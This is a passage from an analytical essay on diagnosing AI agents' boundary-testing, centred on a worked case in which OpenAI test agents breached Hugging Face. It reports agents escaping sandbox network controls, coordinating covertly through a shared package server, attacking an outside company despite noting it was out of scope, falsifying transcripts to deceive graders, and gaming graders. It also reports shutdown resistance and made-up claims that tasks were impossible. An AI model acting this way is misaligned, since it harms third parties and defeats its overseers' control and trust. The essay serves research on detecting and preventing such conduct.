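Wulff is also an author of a study that did find stable differences between models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as morality and concreteness, and repeated each rating five times. They split the rating that model *j* gave word *i* on repetition *k* into

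*y*_ijk = *μ* + *τ*_i + *β*_j + *ι*_ij + *ε*_ijk.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *τ*_i is the models' shared reaction to the word, *β*_j is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, *ι*_ij is the model's particular reaction to the word, and *ε*_ijk is noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and for between 4.8% and 34.0% on individual scales. Chance would have produced less than 0.033%. A model's reactions on one scale also matched its own reactions on other scales better than they matched those of other models.

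Models therefore have individual profiles, at least in how they rate words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these profiles predict anything a model does. But an investigator can apply their formula to boundary-testing by replacing words with environments and ratings with probing. A high *τ*_i would then mean that environment *i* makes every model probe. A high *β*_j would mean that model *j*, like B, probes in every environment, and a high *ι*_ij would mean that model *j*, like A, probes mainly in environment *i*. Since probing is a yes-or-no outcome, the investigator would apply the formula to the log of the odds, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their twelve factors.

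Evidence from safety tests is less clear. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of agent software. He estimated how reliably one overall safety score would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.251, with a 95% interval (0 to 0.879) so wide that it is compatible with almost any conclusion. Averages can also mislead. Software that splits a question among several copies of the model made Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) 16.8 percentage points worse, but made Llama 4's 18.8 points better. The four benchmarks also measure different things, so a model could have a stable tendency on each one and still have no meaningful overall score. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise reports that the same model could score near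 the top in one moral scenario and near the bottom in another, though it used only three scenarios.

Research on models' internal features gives some support to the idea of general traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched an 8-billion-parameter model for features that were more active in, for example, agreeable responses than in disagreeable responses to the same situation. Strengthening or weakening such a feature shifted the model's choices in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. A single feature can influence behaviour in many settings, but the experiment doesn't show that the model behaves consistently when nobody intervenes.

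On this evidence, a broad label such as "a reckless model" is hard to justify, and a narrow claim like the one about model C is more likely to be true.

### Combining stability with origin

The choice of remedy also depends on whether a flawed environment caused the behaviour, either by rewarding it in training or by provoking it in an evaluation. The evidence about the cause comes from audits, matched runs and changes to the evaluation. Most of the evidence about how stable the behaviour is comes from transfer tests.

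| | Behaviour stays when other features change | Behaviour vanishes when features change |
|---|---|---|
| **A flawed environment caused it** | Repair the environment and retrain the model. Limit the model's access until it passes new tests. | Repair the environment and run it again. Don't treat the old episodes as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. |
| **No flawed environment found** | Treat the tendency as the model's own. Examine the other stages of its training, and retrain or restrict it. | Leave the environment alone. Find the feature that triggers the behaviour and check whether real work contains it. |

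Gemini's resistance to shutdown in Google DeepMind's experiments belongs in the top right cell, because it stopped once the priorities were made clear. Gui's models searched for answers in sealed repositories. That behaviour may belong in the top left cell, but nobody has confirmed that the models learned it from leaky training environments.

The bottom right cell is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a model probes only when it has a tight but fair deadline. Relaxing the deadline would produce a clean test result, but the model would still face tight deadlines in deployment.

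An outside investigator often can't tell which row applies without access to the training. They can still choose a column, which is enough to decide whether the model itself needs attention. The row matters more to the developer, because a flawed training environment could teach the same behaviour to the next model. If the search was short, finding no flawed environment is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

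Many results will fall somewhere between an artefact and a disposition. If changing irrelevant features lowers the rate of boundary-testing from 40% to 15%, and noise in the null test is about two points, the features contributed to the behaviour but something else also sustains it. The investigator should report both rates, fix the faults in the environment, and treat the remaining 15% as a possible disposition. It helps to decide before the test how large a fall will count as the behaviour disappearing.

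### Whether enough changes can dissolve any disposition

A sceptic might object that almost any behaviour will stop if an investigator changes enough features. C stops probing when its tasks become solvable, so the sceptic could call its probing an artefact of impossible tasks.

Experiments on moral judgement make this objection harder to dismiss. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories in front of moral choices. In Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant stories, such as one describing a foul smell, lowered the probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average, even when the right choice was obvious. If such irrelevant details can have this effect, few tendencies will survive every possible change.

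A disposition shows itself only under a particular condition. A wine glass is fragile even though it survives a fall onto a mattress. The investigator should write down the condition before testing and then vary only features it doesn't mention. For C, the condition is that the task has no permitted solution. The investigator can test the claim by changing the subject, the tools or the file names, but not by making the task solvable, which removes the condition. A strict prohibition needs separate treatment, because it may suppress a tendency without removing it.

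Someone could abuse this freedom in the other direction and say that model A has a disposition to probe "in environment 1". To rule this out, the condition must not name a particular environment, and it must hold in environments the investigator didn't use to find it. It should also predict behaviour there better than the model's overall average does. If a quarter of C's tasks are impossible, its average is about 11%. As a prediction for a new environment, that average would be 29 points too low for impossible tasks and 10 points too high for solvable ones, while the condition would predict both rates correctly.

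Shaw and colleagues' results don't rule out dispositions of this kind. The shifts they found were fairly regular, since unpleasant stories usually made the moral choice less likely, and the effects in the more capable GPT-4.1 were often too small to confirm. But the results do show that a rate measured with a single wording can be badly wrong, especially for a small model. An investigator should therefore use several wordings in each environment before comparing environments.

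### Models that recognise a test

The environments in such a comparison are usually all tests, and a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Low rates of boundary-testing across all four environments would then look like a stable good disposition but would be an artefact of testing.

Many models can tell tests from real conversations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that each one's activations could be used to tell the two apart better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had noticed a test. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in an evaluation.

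A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When AISI asked after each interaction, version 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks and warns that models are probably sometimes aware without saying so.

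Reading a model's activations doesn't yet reliably show whether it recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each run, but none of the three families of methods they tried could reliably recover that label from the activations. They consider this an easy case, because their model relied on conspicuous cues.

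Recognising a test also doesn't always change behaviour, and experiments that try to switch recognition off are hard to interpret. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. When they held these neurons at their usual level, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But the loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. The same neurons also contribute directly to refusal, and preserving that contribution restored about half of the lost refusals. Much of the fall was therefore a side effect of the intervention rather than evidence that the model had been refusing because it recognised a test.

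Recognising a test could increase boundary-testing rather than reduce it. A model that suspects it is being tested may look for the grader, as o3 did in OpenAI's study, but might probe less in ordinary work.

An investigator can also vary how much an environment resembles a test. They could build some environments from records of real work and make others obviously artificial, then ask the model in separate runs which ones look like tests. If the model probes more in the realistic environments, its good behaviour in the artificial ones was partly an artefact. If it probes about as often in both, the result is more trustworthy, although the model's answer in a separate run can't establish what it recognised in the original one. Kaplan made a similar check and found no difference in results between the questions that looked most like tests and the others, but he could not rule out an effect.

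Logs of real use, if available, are the best check. Without them, the investigator should limit the verdict to what was observed, for example "probes in about 40% of impossible tasks, in four environments that the model usually identified as tests".

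## A worked case: OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts, so there is enough public detail to try most steps of an investigation on this case.

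### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they could all reach a shared server for software packages, like the one the spreadsheet agent had attacked in May. On July 8, some of them began using it to leave each other messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some got past the network controls and reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied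 private data, including four code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it with the breach the next day, and disclosed it on July 21.

The counts of agents and messages come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, working from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

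### What the agents knew

An investigator first has to establish what the tasks permitted. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, with a warning that any other method would fail. Attacking an outside company clearly broke that rule, so reviewers don't have to judge the agents by unstated wishes.

The agents often recognised the limit. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join, and another avoided the most destructive actions but kept going. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered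 alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

This rules out an honest mistake for the agents that recorded the limit. The check for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't show how many of the 700 made such a statement. An agent's stated reason may also differ from the real cause. But the agent quoted above cited two features of its environment, an impossible task and the example of other agents, and a researcher could vary both.

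The labels in this case are only partly reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had most of them read by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of deceiving the grader.

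The transcripts were also a selective sample, since nearly all came from agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 1,200 on the board were probably at most 6% of the total. Their transcripts show what agents did after they found the board, but not why most agents never used it.

### Impossible tasks and a check that nobody had switched on

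The episodes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in many attempts. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This ratio probably exaggerates the effect of having an unsolvable task. An agent that solves its task can stop, so agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board. Comparing agents after the same number of steps would remove that difference, but OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison.

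An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, either. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited with the specified vulnerability. If they are right, models had received passing scores on at least 70 impossible tasks. This could have happened because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. The estimate may also be too high.

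The agent that founded the main board concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output of the faulty code, so the fault could never reveal the flag. It then asked other agents for ideas. But it had started probing the package server hours earlier, while looking for source code or other useful information. This conclusion may explain why it turned to other agents, but probably not why it began probing, though being stuck might explain both.

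The agents' mistaken belief about how they would be graded also contributed to the attack. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags. The agents held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a language model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

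Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, including about 60 for which this was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate, since another agent's record might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters for choosing fixes, because removing published answers would do little to deter an agent that already has the answer and wants to know how to get it accepted.

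An audit of the grader's code would not have revealed this cause, because the agents were reacting to a check they had read about elsewhere. Telling them the check was off would probably have prevented much of the attack, but only because they would have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents also seem to have had no obvious exit option. In some of the few transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, it dropped the idea because it saw no way to do so. Other agents reported problems to the board instead and treated their peers as the authority.

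### What the training record shows

Much of what the agents did in July had already appeared in training. The spreadsheet task with the dead links took place on May 8. On May 12, an agent in another training run couldn't open a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. On May 13, agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By May 26, agents were using the server to reach the internet. OpenAI did not intend any of this, but the main model was in training during the same period.

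On July 6, after agents had overloaded the package server and caused an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh server and erased the old messages. The next ExploitGym agents started on the evening of July 7, and some were exchanging messages by the following afternoon. A few hours later, another agent started the main board without knowing about the first one. These agents couldn't have picked up the habit from the erased messages. The model may have learned it in training, or any capable agent that is stuck might discover that a shared server can hold messages. One way to test this would be to give the same tasks and server to a model that had never trained with such a board.

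OpenAI also describes agents that received a positive reward for getting around obstacles. One had the task that asked for a timestamp the interface couldn't set. Another had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. An algorithm that compares rollouts would strongly reinforce a success like these if the other rollouts failed, but OpenAI doesn't report how the other rollouts scored.

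OpenAI reviewed the reasoning in past rollouts and found that probing rose over part of one training run. Probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Cheating more generally also increased over the training runs that led to the incident, mostly in the form of looking up answers on public websites or in version histories.

These trends are consistent with reward having taught the model to probe, but other causes could produce the same curve. OpenAI admits that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations were hard to avoid at this scale. If these problems became more common during the run, even an unchanged model would have probed more often. Rollouts may also have grown longer, which would have given the model more opportunities to probe. Testing saved checkpoints on a fixed set of tasks would distinguish a change in the model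 from these other explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't give the average advantage of the probing rollouts.

OpenAI explains the unauthorised communication differently. It believes the model learned to work with other agents during legitimate training with a collaboration tool, where doing so was useful, and then carried the behaviour over to tasks where it wasn't allowed. If so, repairing broken tasks would not remove the behaviour, because the model learned it from tasks that worked as intended. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

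The best evidence about where the probing came from would be a matched run with the broken tasks repaired. OpenAI reports no such run, and the outside investigators couldn't supply that evidence either. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training episodes in May and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

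### The nearest thing to a matched run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were hackable, then placed the model in simulations, some of which drew on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated internal and third-party systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

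Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, but weaker evidence that they did so at OpenAI. The 80 environments had a higher concentration of flawed tasks than a normal training run, which mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic also mainly compared the model with an earlier version of itself, rather than with a model trained on repaired copies of the same environments.

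*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the research post on this experiment, adds that the model stayed aligned in evaluations without a clear grader. In a simulation that resembled AISI's incident, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. These results resemble what Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI, where agents knew they were out of bounds and directed most of their effort at the scorer. If OpenAI's model has the same tendency, testers might wrongly clear it after a test without a visible grader.

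### Changing the effort, the setup and the company

Three features of the evaluation could have made the models test boundaries more often without any change to their weights, and the evidence for each has a different weakness.

OpenAI gave agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the figures for unsolved tasks, because OpenAI set the budgets itself. But a longer run gives an agent more time both to find the board by accident and to run out of honest ideas. An investigator could distinguish these explanations by measuring how often agents join per hour of work. If that rate stays level as a run goes on, the extra time is enough to explain the result.

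The largest reported effect came from the software and instructions around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its production setup instead of the lightweight prompts it uses for research models. The production system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI calls the production setup the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, where "harness" means the agent software around a model.

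Because the harness and the prompt changed together, we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. OpenAI doesn't state the two rates or the number of runs either, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. If the starting rate was 50%, a hundredfold fall would leave a rate of 0.5%, and confirming that the true rate was below that would take about 600 clean runs. It would take about 6,000 if the starting rate was 5%. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped running the main model by July 25, so the result may come from a different one.

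Even a confirmed fall of this size would leave open what the model does when a user writes a thinner prompt.

The third feature was the presence of other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. That fits Vaid's finding that agents copy cheats they have seen a teammate get away with. But nobody has rerun the tasks without the board, and these agents had already chosen to take part in unauthorised communication, so they may have been more willing than most to go further. Other agents also weren't necessary for a first step in this direction, since in May an agent in training had already used someone else's credentials to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. The board did let agents share tools and discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability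 probably couldn't have achieved alone.

### Two incidents with different faults

Similar incidents at AISI and Anthropic help show which features of OpenAI's environment were essential. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of old logs that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI published an account of its incident in August.

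| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Allowed | Open by mistake, although the prompt ruled it out |
| Obstacle in the task | Many tasks probably impossible | Faulty prompts in some runs implied that no permitted solution existed | In some runs, the model couldn't reach its intended target |
| Runs with action against outsiders | About 700 of tens of thousands | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |

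The rates in the last row aren't comparable because the models, tasks and opportunities differed. But in all three cases, at least some of the agents had run into an obstacle while trying to do the task the intended way.

AISI's agents had no network barrier to get past, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. This shows that agents can harm outsiders even when their connection isn't blocked. They can also do so when their task is possible, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds when they had everything they needed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The gap suggests a difference between the models, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused, so one agent going out of bounds may have led several others to do the same.

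The evaluators' prompt wrongly told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models at first took real companies' systems for part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison between the models, because they faced different tasks.

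In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By the end of August, it also named two alignment failures, though it still held that the setup had contributed. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted new evidence in a way that preserved its belief that it was in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better. A correct prompt might have prevented all three incidents, but the false prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it recognized that the prompt was false.

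A misleading description of the environment can explain part of Anthropic's incidents but very little of OpenAI's. Many of OpenAI's agents recorded that Hugging Face was a real company outside the scope of their task, and the agents had to defeat controls to reach it.

### Competing readings

OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. This is a reasonable description of the breach's scale, since an attack by 700 agents could not have happened without thousands of parallel runs, large budgets and a shared server. It is less convincing as a description of the underlying behaviour, because more than a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been using improvised boards since May. Models have also left their sandboxes during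 work other than ExploitGym, largely to report that they had finished a task, according to an earlier OpenAI disclosure that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026).

Some security experts blame the instructions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that the model was doing what it was asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* rejects this reading, and the transcripts also count against it. The instructions limited the agents to one vulnerability, and agents wrote that they were exceeding their authority. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The instructions could have been more explicit about third parties, but agents that knew the limit already understood it. They might still have obeyed a firmer instruction, as the result with the production prompt suggests.

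A third view is that the models were gaming the grader because training had taught them to value success. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training a model on tasks gives it goals based on task success, which it then pursues in ways nobody intended. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, likewise suspects that the key to what went wrong is that the behaviour started during training. The agents' interest in the scorer and Anthropic's experiment both support this view.

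The agents' treatment of each other fits this explanation less well. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Many of these volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, and so had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to go ahead. But others wrote that they simply wanted to help their peers. The agents were trying to game the grader, and their training in collaboration may explain why so many of them worked on it together.

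The sharpest criticism, made in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, is that OpenAI's response may conflate mitigating symptoms with reducing misalignment. The piece adds that the rise in probing during training "was not that hidden". The first criticism is fair to the production setup, because OpenAI lists its system prompts among the ways it steers models "to reduce misalignment", although a prompt doesn't change the weights. It is less fair to the response as a whole, since OpenAI also plans changes to training. The company doesn't seem to consider the matter settled either. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in September while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

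The second charge is harder to assess. OpenAI found the trend by searching old rollouts with improved methods after it knew what to look for. But it concedes that it could have responded sooner to some signals. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. In late June, its on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

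The evidence best supports the claim that the main model tends to go out of bounds when it is stuck on a task, has a large budget and has only a light prompt to restrain it. That would provisionally put the breach in the top left cell of the table of origin and stability, as the result of a lasting tendency that flawed training environments helped to cause. The evidence that the tendency is lasting is stronger, because similar behaviour appeared in spreadsheet, protein and hacking tasks over two months. The claim that training environments helped to cause it still depends on a rising curve, a few rewarded examples and another company's experiment.

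OpenAI could test it by training two matched runs from a checkpoint saved before probing began to rise, then giving both resulting models the same tasks with no other agents to consult. The experiment may still be feasible because OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage rather than destroying them.

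## Repairing the environments and checking the repair

A developer can start repairing environments before knowing how much of a model's probing came from them. But a model that has already learned to probe also needs retraining, ideally from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, returned to an earlier checkpoint, and changed the environments before continuing. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

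### Fixing the tasks

Repairs should start with impossible tasks, because a model can earn reward in them only by forbidden means. These tasks also bring out hacking that a model has already learned. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments, and impossible tasks raised its hacking rate from 37% to 97%, according to the blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

Finding broken tasks takes sustained work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for faults that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored the flagged environments only after fixing them. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. It is safer to mark unsolved tasks and keep them out of ordinary training until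 someone finds a permitted solution or a definite obstacle than to delete them all, which would remove too much.

If the obstacle is a missing tool or file, the developer can supply it. In some computer-use tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5, the intended solution was unavailable, and Anthropic found that the model invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts. Supplying what is missing removes the reason for such behaviour, but each added service gives the model something else to exploit. OpenAI's package server was meant to provide agents with the software they needed, but they used it to reach the internet. A local copy of the required files is usually safer than a connection to a shared service.

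Next, the developer should move answers and graders out of the agent's reach. The hardening measures in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success. To find remaining gaps, the developer can use BenchJack, a system from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It sends coding agents to attack a benchmark, guided by eight kinds of flaw that recur in past incidents. The developer can run it again after each repair, though it may miss new kinds of flaw. Moving the answers also doesn't discourage an agent from looking for them, because training still rewards a fruitless search if the rollout succeeds.

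### Stating permissions

Clear permissions can have a large effect on a finished model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with different evidence in front of the model:

| What Anthropic added | Runs in which the model acted on the company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
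| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Nearly all the remaining actions under the banner only read data. The model had assumed it was authorised. It already knew the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model has no rule to follow.

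Not every model responds so well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints results from June 2025 in which METR asked a model in several ways not to cheat. The model still hacked in 70–95% of runs, compared with 80% when it wasn't asked. Newer models generally respond better, but forbidding hacking during training can do harm if hacking still earns reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in Anthropic's experiments of November 2025, strict warnings against hacking during training led to far more misalignment than prompts that allowed it. Developers should therefore close a loophole before forbidding its use, or consider inoculation prompting if they can't close it.

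### Rewarding an honest report

An exit option greatly reduced cheating by two OpenAI models in ImpossibleBench, which involved no training. In training, taking the exit must bring more reward than failing, but if the reward is too high, the model may give up on tasks that are merely hard.

Suppose an honest report earns 1 on an impossible task and 0 on a solvable one, and that the model can't tell which it has. Let *b* be the chance that the task is impossible and *s* the model's chance of success if it isn't. Reporting earns *b* on average, and trying earns (1 − *b*)*s*, so reporting pays better when

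*b* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

On a hard task with *s* = 10%, the model does better by giving up once *b* exceeds 9%. Deducting a point for a false report raises this threshold to 52%. An algorithm such as GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, won't match these thresholds exactly, but it can also encourage the model to give up.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 18.6% of these episodes, the model made up a reason to give up, for example by calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, and then declaring it impossible after all. So that training doesn't reward such excuses, each impossible task should have a solvable counterpart that looks much the same. The model then earns reward only by finding out which one it has.

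The environment also has to give the model a working way to abandon the task. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration had broken the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a third party's systems.

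### Dropping or penalising rollouts

Some rollouts will still go out of bounds, and the developer must decide what to do with those that a monitor catches. The choice affects the others in the group as well. Suppose an impossible task gets eight rollouts, of which six fail honestly and two succeed by probing. The monitor catches one of the two. The advantages, calculated with the GRPO formula, are:

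| Treatment of the caught probe | Caught probe | Missed probe | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward of 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dropped before averaging | none | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalty, reward of −1 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0.00 |

All three repairs reduce the total reinforcement of probing, but each one more strongly reinforces the probe the monitor missed, because that probe now has less competition. The penalty also creates the largest difference between being caught and not.

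Rewarding honest reports of the fault helps here. If two of the six honest rollouts report the fault and earn 1, as the missed probe does, and the caught probe earns 0, the missed probe's advantage falls to +1.29 and each report gets the same advantage.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting hacks on programming problems and found that a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder for a monitor, and a developer who penalises them may punish legitimate exploration. Dropping a doubtful rollout is milder, since the model then learns nothing from it.

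### The IQuest-Q1 pipeline

IQuest Research, the developer of an open-weight coding model, published an unusually complete example of these repairs in October 2026. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes checks at three stages:

1. Before a run, the developers remove files that reveal solutions and cut the version-control history at the task's starting point. For some tasks, they build a fresh environment with only the required materials.
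2. During a run, the software restricts network access and intercepts forbidden tool calls. It tells the agent that it has blocked the operation, and the agent can carry on by other means.
3. After a run, fixed rules and a language model review the commands, outputs and submission. Confirmed hacks don't enter the training data, and people can review suspicious cases.

The developers use the hacks they detect to write new blocking rules. They also test each coding task beforehand with a reference solution and an empty one, and they replace outside services with local stand-ins when a task runs offline.

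The pipeline also sorts failures by cause before the model learns from them. If the model made a mistake, the rollout counts. If the environment or agent software failed for unrelated reasons, the developers mask the failure so that it doesn't affect the weights. If the grader was at fault, they don't use the sample at all. This would have kept OpenAI's spreadsheet task from penalising agents that correctly reported the dead links.

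Blocking with feedback comes closest to teaching a model to stop at a limit, because the agent gets a refusal and can still complete the task honestly. But the agent could also learn to test every limit, since a rollout can still earn full reward after a blocked attempt. IQuest's reward design penalises constraint violations, which could counter this. The report gives benchmark scores for the finished model but no hacking rates with and without the checks, so the pipeline's effect on boundary-testing remains unmeasured.

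### OpenAI's planned changes

Across its reinforcement learning, OpenAI plans to make more use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. It will also train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, and to resist messages that reach them through unverified channels such as the message boards.

OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. Depending on severity, a problem will lead to immediate containment, a correction during training, or a correction before the next run. Monitors will read models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and the most serious alerts will page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

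This reverses the default that applied in June, when on-call staff let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it hasn't published the thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise in probing during training would have crossed one.

### Whether clean environments are enough

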